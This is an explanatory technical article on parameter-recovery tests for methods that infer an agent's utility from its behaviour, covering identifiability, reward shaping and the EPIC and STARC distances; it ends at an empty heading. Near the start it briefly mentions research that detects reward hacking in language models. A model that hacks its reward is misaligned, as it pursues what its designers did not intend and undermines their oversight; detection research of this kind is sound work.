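# Parameter-recovery tests for methods that infer an agent's preferences from its behaviour

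## What a recovery test is and why it is needed

A parameter-recovery test checks whether a method correctly infers an agent's preferences from its behaviour. The tester simulates an agent with a known utility, gives the method only the agent's behaviour, and compares the inferred utility with the true one. Cognitive scientists call this "parameter recovery", and economists run the same exercise as a Monte Carlo experiment. It also appears, often without a name, in machine-learning papers on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the family of methods that infer a reward function from sequences of actions.

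Researchers apply such methods to people, animals and AI systems. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a 360-million-parameter model, fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips, that estimates how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker, 2025) notes that researchers in psychology and neuroscience estimate the reward behind an animal's or a person's behaviour, and may base many later analyses and experiments on that estimate. *IR³* (2026) applies inverse reinforcement learning to a language model to reconstruct the reward that shaped it in training and to detect reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in ways its designers did not intend.

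Researchers cannot check preferences inferred from real behaviour against the true ones, because they have no independent record of, for example, how much weight a traveller gives to hills and scenery. They can check how well the inferred utility explains the behaviour, but this is a weak test. In *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, Arora and Doshi (2021) give the extreme case of a reward of zero everywhere, which is consistent with any behaviour because it makes all actions equally good. Even utilities that favour some actions over others can agree on everything the agent did in the recorded setting but predict different behaviour in a new one. In a simulation, the tester chooses the agent's utility beforehand and can therefore compare the inferred utility with the true one.

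### From utility to behaviour

A *utility*, or *reward function*, is a set of numbers that measure how much an agent values each outcome, or each state and action. Take a woman who chooses every day in a canteen between a sandwich, worth 0.5 to her, and a hot meal, worth 1. If she always took the better option, a hundred lunches would reveal only that she ranks the hot meal higher. People are less regular than that, and the usual description of their irregularity is the Boltzmann rule, which machine-learning researchers call softmax and economists multinomial logit:

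P(a) = exp(β · V(a)) / Σ_b exp(β · V(b))

Here P(a) is the probability that the agent chooses option a, and V(a) is the value of that option to the agent. The exponential function, exp, turns every value into a positive number. The sum in the denominator runs over all the available options b, so that the probabilities add up to one. The remaining symbol, β, is the *choice precision*: how reliably the agent picks the option it values more. At β = 0 the woman in the canteen might as well toss a coin. At β = 2 she takes the hot meal on 73% of days, and at β = 10 on more than 99%. (Notation varies. Psychologists call β the inverse temperature, while Rawat and Rust write the noise as σ, equal to 1/β, and keep the letter β for something else.)

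Rawat and Rust give two explanations for why an agent that knows what it wants might seem to choose at random, and both lead to the Boltzmann rule. Economists suppose that the agent always takes the best option, but that its choice depends partly on temporary circumstances the observer cannot see. If those hidden influences follow a particular bell-like distribution, the choices look to the observer exactly like draws from the Boltzmann rule. Much of the IRL literature instead assumes that the agent directly prefers to vary its choices.

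Most behaviour of interest takes more than one step. O’Briant (2024), in *The Econometrics of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, uses a task small enough to follow by hand. An agent on a five-by-five grid moves up, down, left or right, or stays put, at each step. The centre square gives a reward of 1, the squares immediately to its left and right give 0.95, and all the others give −1. The agent discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.95 per step. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action, or a probability for each action, in every state (here, every square).

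In such a task, V(a) must include the payoffs that follow the action. Staying at the centre forever is worth 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 20. Stepping left and back lowers this total by 0.05, and stepping up and back lowers it by 2. If β = 1 and we ignore later noise, a Boltzmann agent at the centre will therefore step left almost as often as it stays, and step up about a seventh as often as it stays. IRL is meant to infer the payoffs from these frequencies.

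The *behavioural model* is the full set of assumptions about how an agent's utility leads to its choices. It covers how far ahead the agent plans, what it believes about the consequences of its actions, and what kind of noise affects its choices.

### From behaviour back to utility

*Inverse inference* estimates an agent's utility from its observed behaviour. Suppose the woman in the canteen took the hot meal on 73 days out of 100, and an observer assumes she follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 2. Maximum likelihood, the most common method, finds the utility gap between the two lunches that makes her choices most probable, which here is 0.5.

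A Bayesian method returns a probability distribution over the possible utilities, called the posterior. It calculates this by combining the data with a prior, which expresses how plausible each utility was before the data came in. If the prior treats all gaps as equally plausible, the posterior for the canteen centres near 0.5 and puts about 95% of its weight between 0.3 and 0.7. Larger problems seldom allow an exact calculation, so programs approximate the posterior, often by random sampling. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026), for instance, uses 500 rounds of sampling, the first 100 of which only let the process settle. In its simulated task, where two colour features out of sixteen affected the reward, the method recovered the weights of those two accurately and estimated the other fourteen as near zero.

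Either kind of answer depends on the behavioural model. If the observer had assumed β = 1, the same 73 hot meals would have implied a gap of 1, twice the true one. The observer could not have detected this mistake from the lunches alone, because the rule depends only on the product of β and the scale of the utility.

### The test as a loop

A recovery test wraps this inference in a simulation:

1. Choose a true utility and write it into a *generating agent*, the agent whose behaviour the method will receive.
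2. Simulate the agent's behaviour in the task.
3. Hide the truth, and pass on only what a real study would have recorded.
4. Run the whole inference pipeline on that record.
5. Compare the inferred utility with the true one.
6. Go back to the start with another utility, and repeat many times.

Wilson and Collins give a worked example from psychology in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (2019). Their simulated agent chooses repeatedly between two slot machines that pay out with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. It learns from the results and chooses by the Boltzmann rule. The hidden parameters are its learning rate and choice precision. A test of preference inference would hide a utility instead, but the procedure is the same. Wilson and Collins drew new values for both parameters 1,000 times, simulated the choices, fitted the model by maximum likelihood, and plotted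 fitted against true values. Agreement was fairly good overall but worse outside a middle range of choice precision.

The repetition in step 6 guards against luck. A program that returned a gap of 0.5 regardless of the data would look perfect in a single trial where the true gap was 0.5. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), a study of how people learn the values of others, therefore uses seven true altruism values between −1 and 1. Each of 63 simulated agents met 15 partners, and the true and fitted values correlated at 0.891 over the resulting 945 pairs.

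The word "whole" in step 4 is easy to neglect. *A Bayesian latent class reinforcement learning framework* (2025), on travel behaviour, fits each of 100 simulated datasets with the same priors, constraints and approximation it uses for the real data, so the test could reveal an error in any of them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026), which models how far ahead people plan, has a narrower recovery check. It refits one stage of the model while holding fixed the policies for each planning depth. The paper acknowledges this limit, and also that the agents generating the data use the model's own policies.

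The check is a *matched test* because the generating agent follows the behavioural model that the inference assumes. In a *mismatched test*, the generating agent departs from that model in a way that the tester knows. O'Briant's grid can be used for both. In one version, the agent behaves irregularly because its preferences shift. At every step, a new random amount is added to the value of each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest total. In the other version, the irregularity comes from wind. The agent takes its best action with probability 0.7, and otherwise wind causes it to take one of the five actions at random. For an inference method that assumes shifting preferences, data from the first version provide a matched test and data from the second provide a mismatched test.

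Most recovery tests in the literature are matched, meaning that they test a method on data generated by its own model. These tests are easier to pass than tests on data from a different model. Wilson and Collins call success in a matched test a "best-case scenario", since the process behind real behaviour is probably far more complex than any model of it. Researchers on inverse problems call matched testing the "inverse crime".

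### Where the practice comes from

The models originated in econometrics. Daniel McFadden showed in 1973 how to estimate utilities from single choices with the multinomial logit formula, and John Rust extended the approach in 1987 to decisions that unfold over time, using the replacement of bus engines as his example. Rust's algorithm, the nested fixed point, starts with a guessed utility, solves the agent's planning problem under that guess, computes the probability of the observed choices, and adjusts the guess until the probability stops rising. Econometricians compare such estimators with Monte Carlo experiments, in which they simulate many datasets from known parameters and report the average and spread of the estimates. O'Briant's study follows this pattern, with 20 simulated datasets for each condition.

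IRL had recovery tests from its first paper. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out to infer a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They found that many reward functions usually fit, and proposed picking the one that best separates the observed policy from other policies. They then tried the method on small tasks with known rewards. Shaz-5's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, a public reimplementation, describes three of these tasks. In the simplest, an agent crosses a five-by-five grid from the lower-left corner to the upper-right, with a 30% chance at each move of going in a random direction. The method has to reconstruct the reward from the agent's policy. A picture reproduced in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) shows that only one square carried any reward. The grid test was matched, because the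 policy was optimal, as the method assumed. In the other two tasks, a car had to climb out of a valley and an agent had to cross a continuous version of the grid.

The grid became a standard benchmark. *Behavior Pattern Recognition using A New Representation Model* (2013) uses a ten-by-ten version in which the learner does not know the reward behind the simulated movements. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues used Ng and Russell's formulation on a sixteen-by-sixteen grid. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the true one, where a random reward would score about 0. The best action under the recovered reward matched the best action under the true reward on 94% of squares. The documentation for the econirl software also describes a task of this kind, with an eight-by-eight grid, a known utility and 500 simulated walks.

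Cognitive scientists made the check a rule of good practice. Wilson and Collins, who credit a 2011 paper by Nilsson and colleagues, call it a crucial part of any analysis that relies on a fitted model, and the recent studies of travel, altruism and planning follow their procedure closely. Most recently, researchers have applied the test to language models. *IR³* takes five existing reward models as the known truth, starts from the language model Llama-2-7B, and compares the reconstructed reward with each of them.

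### Three questions for a test

A matched test is a natural way to check the code for bugs, since otherwise only a shortage of data should keep the method from recovering the right answer. Wilson and Collins say that in their experience a bug is "fairly likely" when recovery is poor. The test also exposes limits that debugging cannot remove. O'Briant ran a version of Ng and Russell's algorithm on a grid with true payoffs of 1, 0.36, 0.36, 0.33 and −1, and it returned 1, 0, 0, 0 and −1. The program worked as designed, but the design allows only payoffs of −1, 0 and 1.

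A parameter is *identifiable* if unlimited data of the given kind would determine its value. O'Briant shows how a utility can fail to be identifiable in the windy grid. An agent there either takes its best action or moves at random, so its mistakes don't show how much worse the second-best action was. One method in the study, a modification of a 2004 algorithm by Pieter Abbeel and Ng, simulated the wind correctly. With 1,000 observations, it still estimated the utility of the squares beside the centre at 0.58 on average, against a true value of 0.95. The standard deviation across datasets was 0.65, and the average with 500 observations was 0.64. When the noise came from shifting preferences, which make small losses more common than large ones, the same method gave 0.93.

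Only a mismatched test can show whether a method's answer stays accurate when its behavioural model is wrong. O'Briant gave Rust's algorithm, which assumes shifting preferences, 1,000 matched observations and 1,000 windy ones, and rescaled its estimates to run from −1 to 1. For true payoffs of 1, 0.95 and −1, it returned 0.99, 0.94 and −1 on the matched data and 1, −0.87 and −0.81 on the windy data. The rescaling largely fixes the top and bottom of the range, so the second estimate is the informative one, and it moved from nearly the best payoff on the grid to nearly the worst. A windy agent that has reached the centre tries to stay there, but gusts push it sideways as often as up or down. The algorithm treated these moves as choices, so it rated the squares beside the centre no more attractive than those above and below it.

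## Deciding what counts as recovering the utility

The tester should rarely expect the inferred utility to equal the true one, because different utilities can produce the same behaviour. If a simulated diner values a hot meal at 1 and the method returns 11, the method may not have made a mistake. The tester therefore has to decide which differences count as errors before running the test, because otherwise they could pick whichever measure makes the results look best.

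### Utilities that produce the same behaviour

Adding a constant to every utility changes no choice. Suppose the woman in the canteen values the sandwich at 10.5 and the hot meal at 11, instead of 0.5 and 1. In the Boltzmann rule, the extra 10 multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by exp(10β), which cancels. With β = 2, she still takes the hot meal on 73% of days. The same holds in a task with many steps if the agent cannot change the number of steps. If it can, an extra point per step gives it a reason to prolong the task.

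As the canteen example showed, choices reveal only the product of β and the scale of the utility. An agent with utilities of 2 and 1 and β = 1 behaves the same as one with utilities of 4 and 2 and β = 0.5. Each takes its preferred option with probability e²/(e² + e), or about 0.73. If an agent always takes the best option, rescaling its utilities doesn't change its choices, even without a matching change in β.

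Tasks with several steps allow a subtler change called *potential shaping*, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell analysed in 1999. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and alter the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a:

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor. To see why the best policy survives, add up the extra terms along a route s₀, s₁, …, s_T, discounting each step:

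[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the terms in Φ(s₀) and γ^T Φ(s_T) remain. Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy because the agent has not yet acted. γ^T Φ(s_T) goes to zero in an endless task with γ below 1, and it is zero in a finite task if all final states have zero potential. Shaping therefore changes every policy's total reward from a given start by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. A Boltzmann agent that plans ahead also behaves the same, since shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same Φ(s).

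For example, an agent can travel from a start to a goal through one halfway stop, with a reward of 0 for the first step, 10 for the second, and γ = 1. Shaping with a potential of 6 at the halfway stop and 0 at the other two states changes the first reward to 0 + 6 − 0 = 6 and the second to 10 + 0 − 6 = 4, so the total is still 10. If there is also a shortcut straight to the goal with a reward of 7, shaping leaves that reward at 7, and the agent takes the longer route under both reward functions. A method that inferred the shaped rewards would therefore predict this agent's behaviour perfectly. However, a tester who compared them with the original rewards step by step would record two errors of size 6.

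The equivalence holds only for agents whose discount factor is the γ in the formula. An impatient agent with a discount factor of 0.5 values the longer route at 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 under the original reward, so it prefers the shortcut. Under the shaped reward, it values the longer route at 6 + 0.5 × 4 = 8, so it prefers the longer route.

The agent's behaviour also doesn't depend on how reward is divided among an action's possible outcomes, as long as the expected reward stays the same. If an action leads to either of two squares with equal probability, rewards of 10 and 0 for the two landings have the same expected value as rewards of 5 and 5, so the agent treats them alike. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) uses a theorem that two reward functions put all policies in the same order, in a given environment, exactly when one can be turned into the other by a combination of positive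 scaling, potential shaping and dividing reward differently in this way.

The extreme case is again a constant reward, which makes every policy optimal. Zhu and colleagues warn that their method is likely to return a reward of zero everywhere when the observed animal or person switches between conflicting goals. But Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that researchers have drawn too pessimistic a conclusion from this example. A noisy behavioural model predicts indifferent choices when payoffs are equal, so 73 hot meals in 100 lunches are strong evidence against indifference.

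### The trade-off between utility and planning

So far the behavioural model has been known, apart from β. If the method must also infer how the agent plans, the ambiguity becomes much worse. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a reward function and a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can output the same policy whatever the reward.

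Suppose the woman in the canteen takes the hot meal every day. She may like it best and choose well, like it least and choose as badly as possible, or not care about food and follow a fixed habit. All three explanations predict the same lunches. Under the Boltzmann rule, a utility gap of 0.5 with β = 2 gives the same probabilities as a gap of −0.5 with β = −2.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not help. They measure the simplicity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Running the planner on the reward yields the policy, so no pair can have a much shorter description than the policy. The contrived explanations come close to that minimum. The habit explanation, for example, adds to the policy only a line that ignores the reward and a reward of zero. Reversing the sign of both the reward and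 the planner adds only a few symbols to any description, so the true explanation and its exact opposite are about equally simple. The realistic explanation is probably longer than the contrived ones because it has to specify every human bias in detail, including why an irrelevant number sways people's bids for chocolate more than their bids for wine.

That last step is an informal argument, and the whole result depends on the choice of programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the realistic explanation is the shortest. The problem of opposite explanations is the hardest to solve. They predict the same action in every environment, so watching the agent in more environments can't tell them apart. An assistant that adopted the wrong one would try to give the woman what she likes least.

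Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer must add assumptions about the planner or the reward that cannot be derived from behaviour alone. Most methods make such assumptions without stating them. Requiring β to be positive, for instance, rules out the woman who chooses as badly as possible. An advantage of a recovery test is that the tester knows both the true planner and the true utility. If the method holds the planner fixed, the tester needs to score only the utility. If it estimates both, the tester should score both, because errors in the two can cancel. For example, an estimate with half the true β and twice the true utility gap predicts the same choices as the true values.

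### What the data can identify

The ambiguities in the constant and the scale are easy to remove. The tester can *normalise* the utilities, for example by subtracting the lowest value and dividing by the range. Utilities of 2, 1 and 3 then become 0.5, 0 and 1, and so do utilities of 24, 14 and 34. The tester has to normalise the true and the recovered utilities in the same way. Fixing β at 1 in both the simulation and the inference also settles the scale.

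Shaping is harder to remove, because it leaves one free number for every state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much freedom remains for *entropy-regularised* agents. Such an agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for varying its actions, with a weight λ on the bonus. The result is the Boltzmann rule with β = 1/λ. Suppose that an observer has unlimited data and so knows π(a|s), the probability of each action a in each state s. Pick any function v that assigns a number to each state. The reward

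f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

then produces exactly the observed policy, where E[v(s′)] is the average of v over the states that may follow. The chosen v turns out to be the agent's own value function, the total it expects from each state onwards. Behaviour in one environment therefore says nothing about v.

Cao and colleagues explain this by counting degrees of freedom. O'Briant's grid has 25 squares and 5 actions, so a general reward function has 125 entries. The five action probabilities on each square add up to one, so the policy has only 100 independent numbers. It therefore leaves 25 degrees of freedom in the reward undetermined, one for each square.

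A researcher can supply the missing 25 numbers by *anchoring* an action, which means assuming that its reward is zero in every state. If the anchored action is staying put, the formula above gives v(s) = γ E[v(s′)] − λ log π(stay|s) for each square. These equations have exactly one solution when γ is below 1. econirl's *Simulation Study* uses an anchor in a task with 32 states and 3 actions, where a neural network represents the reward. It checks the recovered rewards, policy, values and predictions for altered settings against the true ones, but not the network weights, because different weights can represent the same reward.

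An anchor is an assumption about the agent's preferences, and it can be false. If an agent enjoys resting on some squares more than on others, a reward that assigns zero to resting on every square will still reproduce the agent's behaviour in the original grid, but it may predict the wrong behaviour in a new one. In a matched test, the tester should give the generating agent a reward that satisfies the anchor. The tester can then use a reward that violates the anchor to measure how much error the false assumption causes.

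Another remedy is to assume that the reward depends only on the state, which cuts the unknowns in the grid from 125 to 25. Cao and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment, such a reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if a chain of links connects every pair of states. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from some common state. A grid without wind meets this condition, because from any square the agent can either stay or move to a neighbour.

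The remaining remedy is to watch the agent in more than one environment. This works for the impatient agent above because it takes the shortcut under one reward and the longer route under the other, so its choice reveals which reward is correct. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments usually suffice to identify the reward up to a constant, if the reward is the same in both and the discount factors or the effects of actions differ enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates the precise meaning of "enough" in terms of shaping, as the requirement that only trivial potentials yield an altered reward that fits the behaviour in both environments. Two environments that barely differ can meet this condition and still be useless, because small errors in the estimated policies then cause large errors in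 the inferred reward.

When only the effects of actions differ, the proof assumes that the reward depends only on the state and the action. If the reward may also depend on the next state, potential shaping preserves behaviour whatever the actions do, and detecting the shaping requires a new discount factor.

Kim and colleagues distinguish two levels of identifiability for entropy-regularised agents that act for a fixed number of steps in deterministic environments. A reward is *weakly* identifiable if the data determine the differences in total reward between routes from the same start. It is *strongly* identifiable if the data determine the reward for each action in each state, up to a single constant added to all of them. In this setting, a reward is always weakly identifiable if there is a single starting state. If the agent can reach every state from every other state and has enough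 steps, the reward is strongly identifiable exactly when no whole number above 1 divides the length of every loop in the environment.

For example, suppose that every move in a maze takes a mouse from the left half to the right half or back, so that every loop has an even length. Add 1 to all rewards on the left and subtract 1 from all rewards on the right. Without discounting, the total reward changes by the same amount for every route of a given length from the same start, so the mouse behaves as before. Kim and colleagues advise the experimenter to let the mouse stay where it is, which adds a loop of length 1 and breaks the pattern. Loops of different lengths can also break the pattern. Cao and colleagues give an example with three states and loops of two and three steps, where seven steps are enough.

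These results are consistent with the 25 free numbers in the grid, where the agent had no deadline and behaved the same way at all times. An agent with a deadline weighs the future differently when it has three steps left than when it has thirty, so the observer in effect sees it in several environments.

No amount of data is enough to recover the utility if the agent's actions don't affect what happens. Kim and colleagues describe an environment in which every action leads to a random state. One state has a reward 10 higher than the others, but the agent cannot make reaching it more likely, so it acts at random, as it would if all states had the same reward. Any method would fail a recovery test in such an environment.

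### Four scores for one answer

After deciding which differences to ignore, the tester needs a score to measure the rest. The same result can pass on one score and fail on another. Suppose an agent's true utilities for three options are A = 2, B = 1 and C = 3, but the simulation offers it only A and B, and the method recovers 2, 1 and 0. A score based on predicting choices between A and B would pass this result, while a score that compares the full rankings would fail it because the method puts C last instead of first.

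| Score | Result |
|---|---|
| Parameter error, with B anchored at zero | 0 for A, 3 for C |
| Correlation over all three options | −0.5 |
| Regret when A and B are on offer | 0 |
| Regret when A, B and C are on offer | 1 |

*Regret* is the true utility that the agent would lose if someone used the recovered utility to choose for it. If the options are A and B, A ranks highest under both utilities, so the regret is 0. If C is also an option, A still ranks highest under the recovered utility, but its true utility is 2 and C's is 3, so the regret is 1.

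The method had no information about C, so its 0 came from a prior or a default setting. If the true value of C had been 0, the simulated agent would have behaved the same way and the method would have returned the same numbers, but every score would have been perfect. To measure how well the method learns from behaviour, a tester should score only A and B, or include C among the agent's options.

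**Parameter error** is the difference between the true and recovered numbers. Without normalisation it is close to meaningless. Skalse and colleagues show that a reward function and a thousand times that function are far apart but rank all policies identically, while a tiny reward function and its negative are close together but rank all policies in opposite orders. The choice of normalisation matters too. If the tester rescales both answers to run from 0 to 1, instead of anchoring B, the true utilities of A, B and C become 0.5, 0 and 1 and the recovered ones 1, 0.5 and 0. A and B now show errors of 0.5 each, although the method got the gap between them exactly right, because the mistake about C changed which options set the ends of the scale.

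**Distances that ignore shaping.** A correlation ignores both constants and positive scaling. Cosine similarity, which Zhu and colleagues used for their grid, ignores only scaling. In the example it comes to 0.60, a flattering figure next to a correlation of −0.5. Neither measure ignores shaping. For tasks with several steps, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, therefore introduced the EPIC distance, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first converts each reward function R to a standard form:

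C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters inside the average stand for states and actions drawn at random from distributions that the tester chooses. If shaping raises the potential of s, the reward for leaving s and the average reward for leaving s fall by the same amount, so subtracting the average cancels the change. The other terms cancel the potential of s′ and any added constant, so all shaped versions of a reward have the same standard form. The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions and converts it to a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0, uncorrelated ones about 0.71, and opposite ones 1.

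Gleave and colleagues tested whether this distance predicts how well an agent performs after training on a learned reward. In their maze, a point has to get around a wall to reach a goal. An agent trained on the true reward scored −5.19. A reward learned from direct labels and one learned from comparisons between routes had distances of 0.04 and 0.07 from the truth, and agents trained on them scored −5.47 and −5.57. Two rewards learned by adversarial IRL, which trains a reward and an imitating policy together, had distances of 0.57 and 0.78, and new agents trained on them scored −27.3 and −30.7. The imitating policies themselves had scored −5.43 and −5.05, about as well as the agent trained on the true reward, so a tester who checked only the imitation would have accepted two badly wrong rewards. When the researchers moved the wall, the distances measured in the old maze still separated the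 good rewards from the bad ones.

The distance depends on which transitions the tester includes. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage, which matches the true reward except that it is higher near one remote spot. Its distance from the true reward was only 0.02 with transitions from a randomly moving agent, which seldom reaches that spot, but 0.40 with a mixture of random and expert movement. An agent trained on Mirage scored −30.4. Including more transitions may make the distance less reliable, however. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that EPIC's first step evaluates a learned reward on transitions unlike any in its training data, where its values may be inaccurate.

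Gleave and colleagues also prove that the regret of an optimal policy is at most a constant times the EPIC distance, even if the effects of actions change. With γ = 0.95, the constant is at least 320 times the typical size of a reward, while receiving a reward of that size at every step gives a discounted total of only 20 times that size. The bound is therefore useful only when the distance is very small.

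STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, gives a tighter link to regret by using the environment's dynamics, meaning the probabilities with which actions lead to states. Skalse and colleagues construct it in three steps:

1. Remove shaping and the averaging over landings. One way is to pick any policy, compute its value V(s) from each state under the reward in question, and replace the reward of each action by the average of R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′) over the possible next states.
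2. Divide the result by its overall size, which removes the scale.
3. Measure the ordinary distance between the two results.

A STARC distance is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. It also gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case regret, measured as a share of the gap between the best and the worst policy. A small distance therefore guarantees a small loss, and a large one guarantees that some policy change that looks like an improvement under the recovered reward causes a substantial loss under the true one. EPIC gives no such lower bound, and no distance that ignores the dynamics could, because regret is always zero where actions have no effect.

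In a comparison of 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, a STARC distance correlated somewhat more strongly with regret than EPIC did (0.86 against 0.78). But STARC is harder to estimate in continuous tasks. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between a reward and a shaped copy of it, when the correct distance is 0. The estimates still put five rewards in the expected order, so in such tasks a tester can use them to rank methods but not to conclude that an inferred reward matches the true one.

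Because STARC uses the dynamics, a distance of 0 holds only for the environment in which the tester computed it. In the earlier example, an action leads to two squares with equal probability. If the true rewards are 10 and 0 and the recovered rewards are 5 and 5, the STARC distance is 0. If the wind then changes so that the better square is nine times as likely as the other, the action's true expected reward is 9, but the recovered reward still gives 5.

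**Regret.** Regret measures what most users care about, but only in the situations that the tester tries. Gleave and colleagues give an example much like the earlier one, in which a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the method learns that C is better than B. The agent correctly goes to A while it can, but goes to C, the worst option, when A becomes unreachable. To calculate regret, the tester also has to find the best policy for the recovered reward. The tester can calculate this policy exactly in a small grid, but has to train an agent in a large task. If that agent does badly, the tester cannot tell whether the reward or the training was at fault.

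### Matching the score to the use

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) distinguish using IRL to imitate an agent from using it to understand what the agent wants. For imitation, the recovered reward need not be the agent's own as long as the imitation succeeds, so regret in the original environment is the right score. For understanding, that score is too lenient, because it can be zero even when the recovered reward is wrong about everything the agent never had a chance to choose.

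If the finding is the recovered parameter, as with a person's altruism or a traveller's dislike of hills, the tester should report parameter error, normalised to suit the claim. Many such claims are about trade-offs, such as how many extra minutes a cyclist would ride to avoid a climb. This trade-off is a ratio of two weights, so any unknown scale they share cancels, and the tester can compare the true and recovered ratios directly.

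If the purpose is to predict or serve the agent in new circumstances, the tester should measure regret in environments changed to resemble those circumstances, for example by adding or removing options, moving walls, or changing the discount factor. If nobody can list the circumstances in advance, a reward distance covers a wider range of them. STARC is the better choice if the tester knows or can simulate the new environment's dynamics, and EPIC is better if not.

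## Designing the simulation

The result of a recovery test depends on the simulation as well as on the method. Almost any method can look accurate if the simulated agents have strong preferences, make few mistakes and supply thousands of choices each. Statisticians plan simulations with a scheme called ADEMP, which Morris, White and Crowther (2017) introduced in *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*. A plan for testing a method on people like the woman in the canteen might read:

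| Part of the plan | Example |
|---|---|
| Aims | Find out whether 100 lunches reveal how strongly a person prefers the hot meal |
| Data-generating mechanisms | Boltzmann agents with utility gaps from −1 to 1 and β = 2 |
| Estimands | The utility gap, with β fixed |
| Methods | Maximum likelihood and a Bayesian method |
| Performance measures | Average error, and how often a 95% interval contains the true gap |

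An estimand is the quantity the method should estimate. Morris and colleagues note that researchers usually spend the most time on the data-generating mechanisms. In a recovery test, these are the generating agent, its environment and the amount of behaviour the agent produces.

### Where the true utilities come from

The tester can draw the true utilities from a broad range, take them from published studies, or use the values the method fitted to the real data.

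A broad range of true values shows where recovery breaks down, including at values nobody expected. But it can also make the method look more accurate than it is. If the method's errors and the true utilities both have a standard deviation of 0.3, the correlation between true and recovered values is about 0.71. If the tester triples the spread of the true utilities, the correlation rises to 0.95, although the method is no more accurate.

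Basing parameters on published values keeps the simulated agents realistic. In *Parameter and Model Recovery of Reinforcement Learning Models for Restless Bandit Problems*, Danwitz, Mathar and colleagues (2022) simulated people choosing repeatedly among four slot machines whose average payouts drift over time. They drew parameters for 125 agents from distributions based on an earlier study of human players. One of the published spreads was very small, probably because the earlier study had used a hierarchical model, which pulls each person's estimate towards the group average, so they used the spread of the individual estimates instead. When researchers fit each person separately, the spread of the estimates is too wide because it includes estimation error.

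Simulating agents with the parameter values fitted to the real data tests the method in the range that matters for the study's conclusions, but it can hide a bias. Suppose a method returns 0.3 whether a person's true altruism is 0.3 or 0.8. A tester who simulates agents only at the fitted value of 0.3 will see perfect recovery and miss the error. A safer design covers a broad range of values and reports scores separately for the part that contains the fitted ones.

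Many researchers choose parameter values without using data. Morris and colleagues reviewed 100 medical-statistics papers with simulations. Of the 97 papers whose simulations generated data from an explicit model, 69 used parameter values that were not based on data.

If the method is Bayesian, the simulation can also draw the true utilities from the method's own prior. If the program is correct and the agents follow the assumed model, 95% posterior intervals will then contain the true values 95% of the time on average, which makes the prior a good choice for finding bugs. Coverage can still differ for particular true values, because a prior centred on zero pulls the estimates for agents with extreme preferences towards zero.

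### How noisy the agent should be

The simulated agent should be about as erratic as the real one. In the canteen, with a true gap of 0.5, 100 lunches and a known β of 2, the estimated gap has a standard error of about 0.11. If β is only 0.2, the standard error is about 1, twice the gap. A tester who simulates diners with a β of 2 when real diners have a β closer to 0.2 will greatly overrate the method's accuracy.

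Too little noise can also make estimation fail. At β = 10, the woman takes the sandwich on fewer than 1% of days, so about half of simulated 100-day records contain no sandwich. For those records, maximum likelihood gives no finite estimate of the gap, because a larger gap always fits better.

The tester cannot simply copy β from another task, because its effect depends on the scale of the utilities. The human players on whom Danwitz and colleagues modelled their simulated agents had an average β of about 0.23. Payouts in that task centred on 50 points, and a player with this β would choose the better of two machines 76% of the time if it was worth five points more. In the canteen, an agent with the same β would choose the hot meal on only 53% of days.

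Matching behaviour is therefore better than matching β. In Danwitz and colleagues' simulation, players chose the best machine on 65% of trials and switched machines on 29%. An experimenter can calculate the same figures for real participants and adjust the simulation if the two sets differ.

An average level of noise can hide failures among the most erratic people, so the tester should also score them separately. In the quarter of Danwitz and colleagues' agents with the lowest β, the correlations between true and recovered parameters were still between 0.89 and 0.94. These results are reassuring but imprecise, because a quarter of 125 agents is only about 31. With a sample that small, a correlation of 0.92 has a 95% interval from roughly 0.84 to 0.96.

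### An environment with real trade-offs

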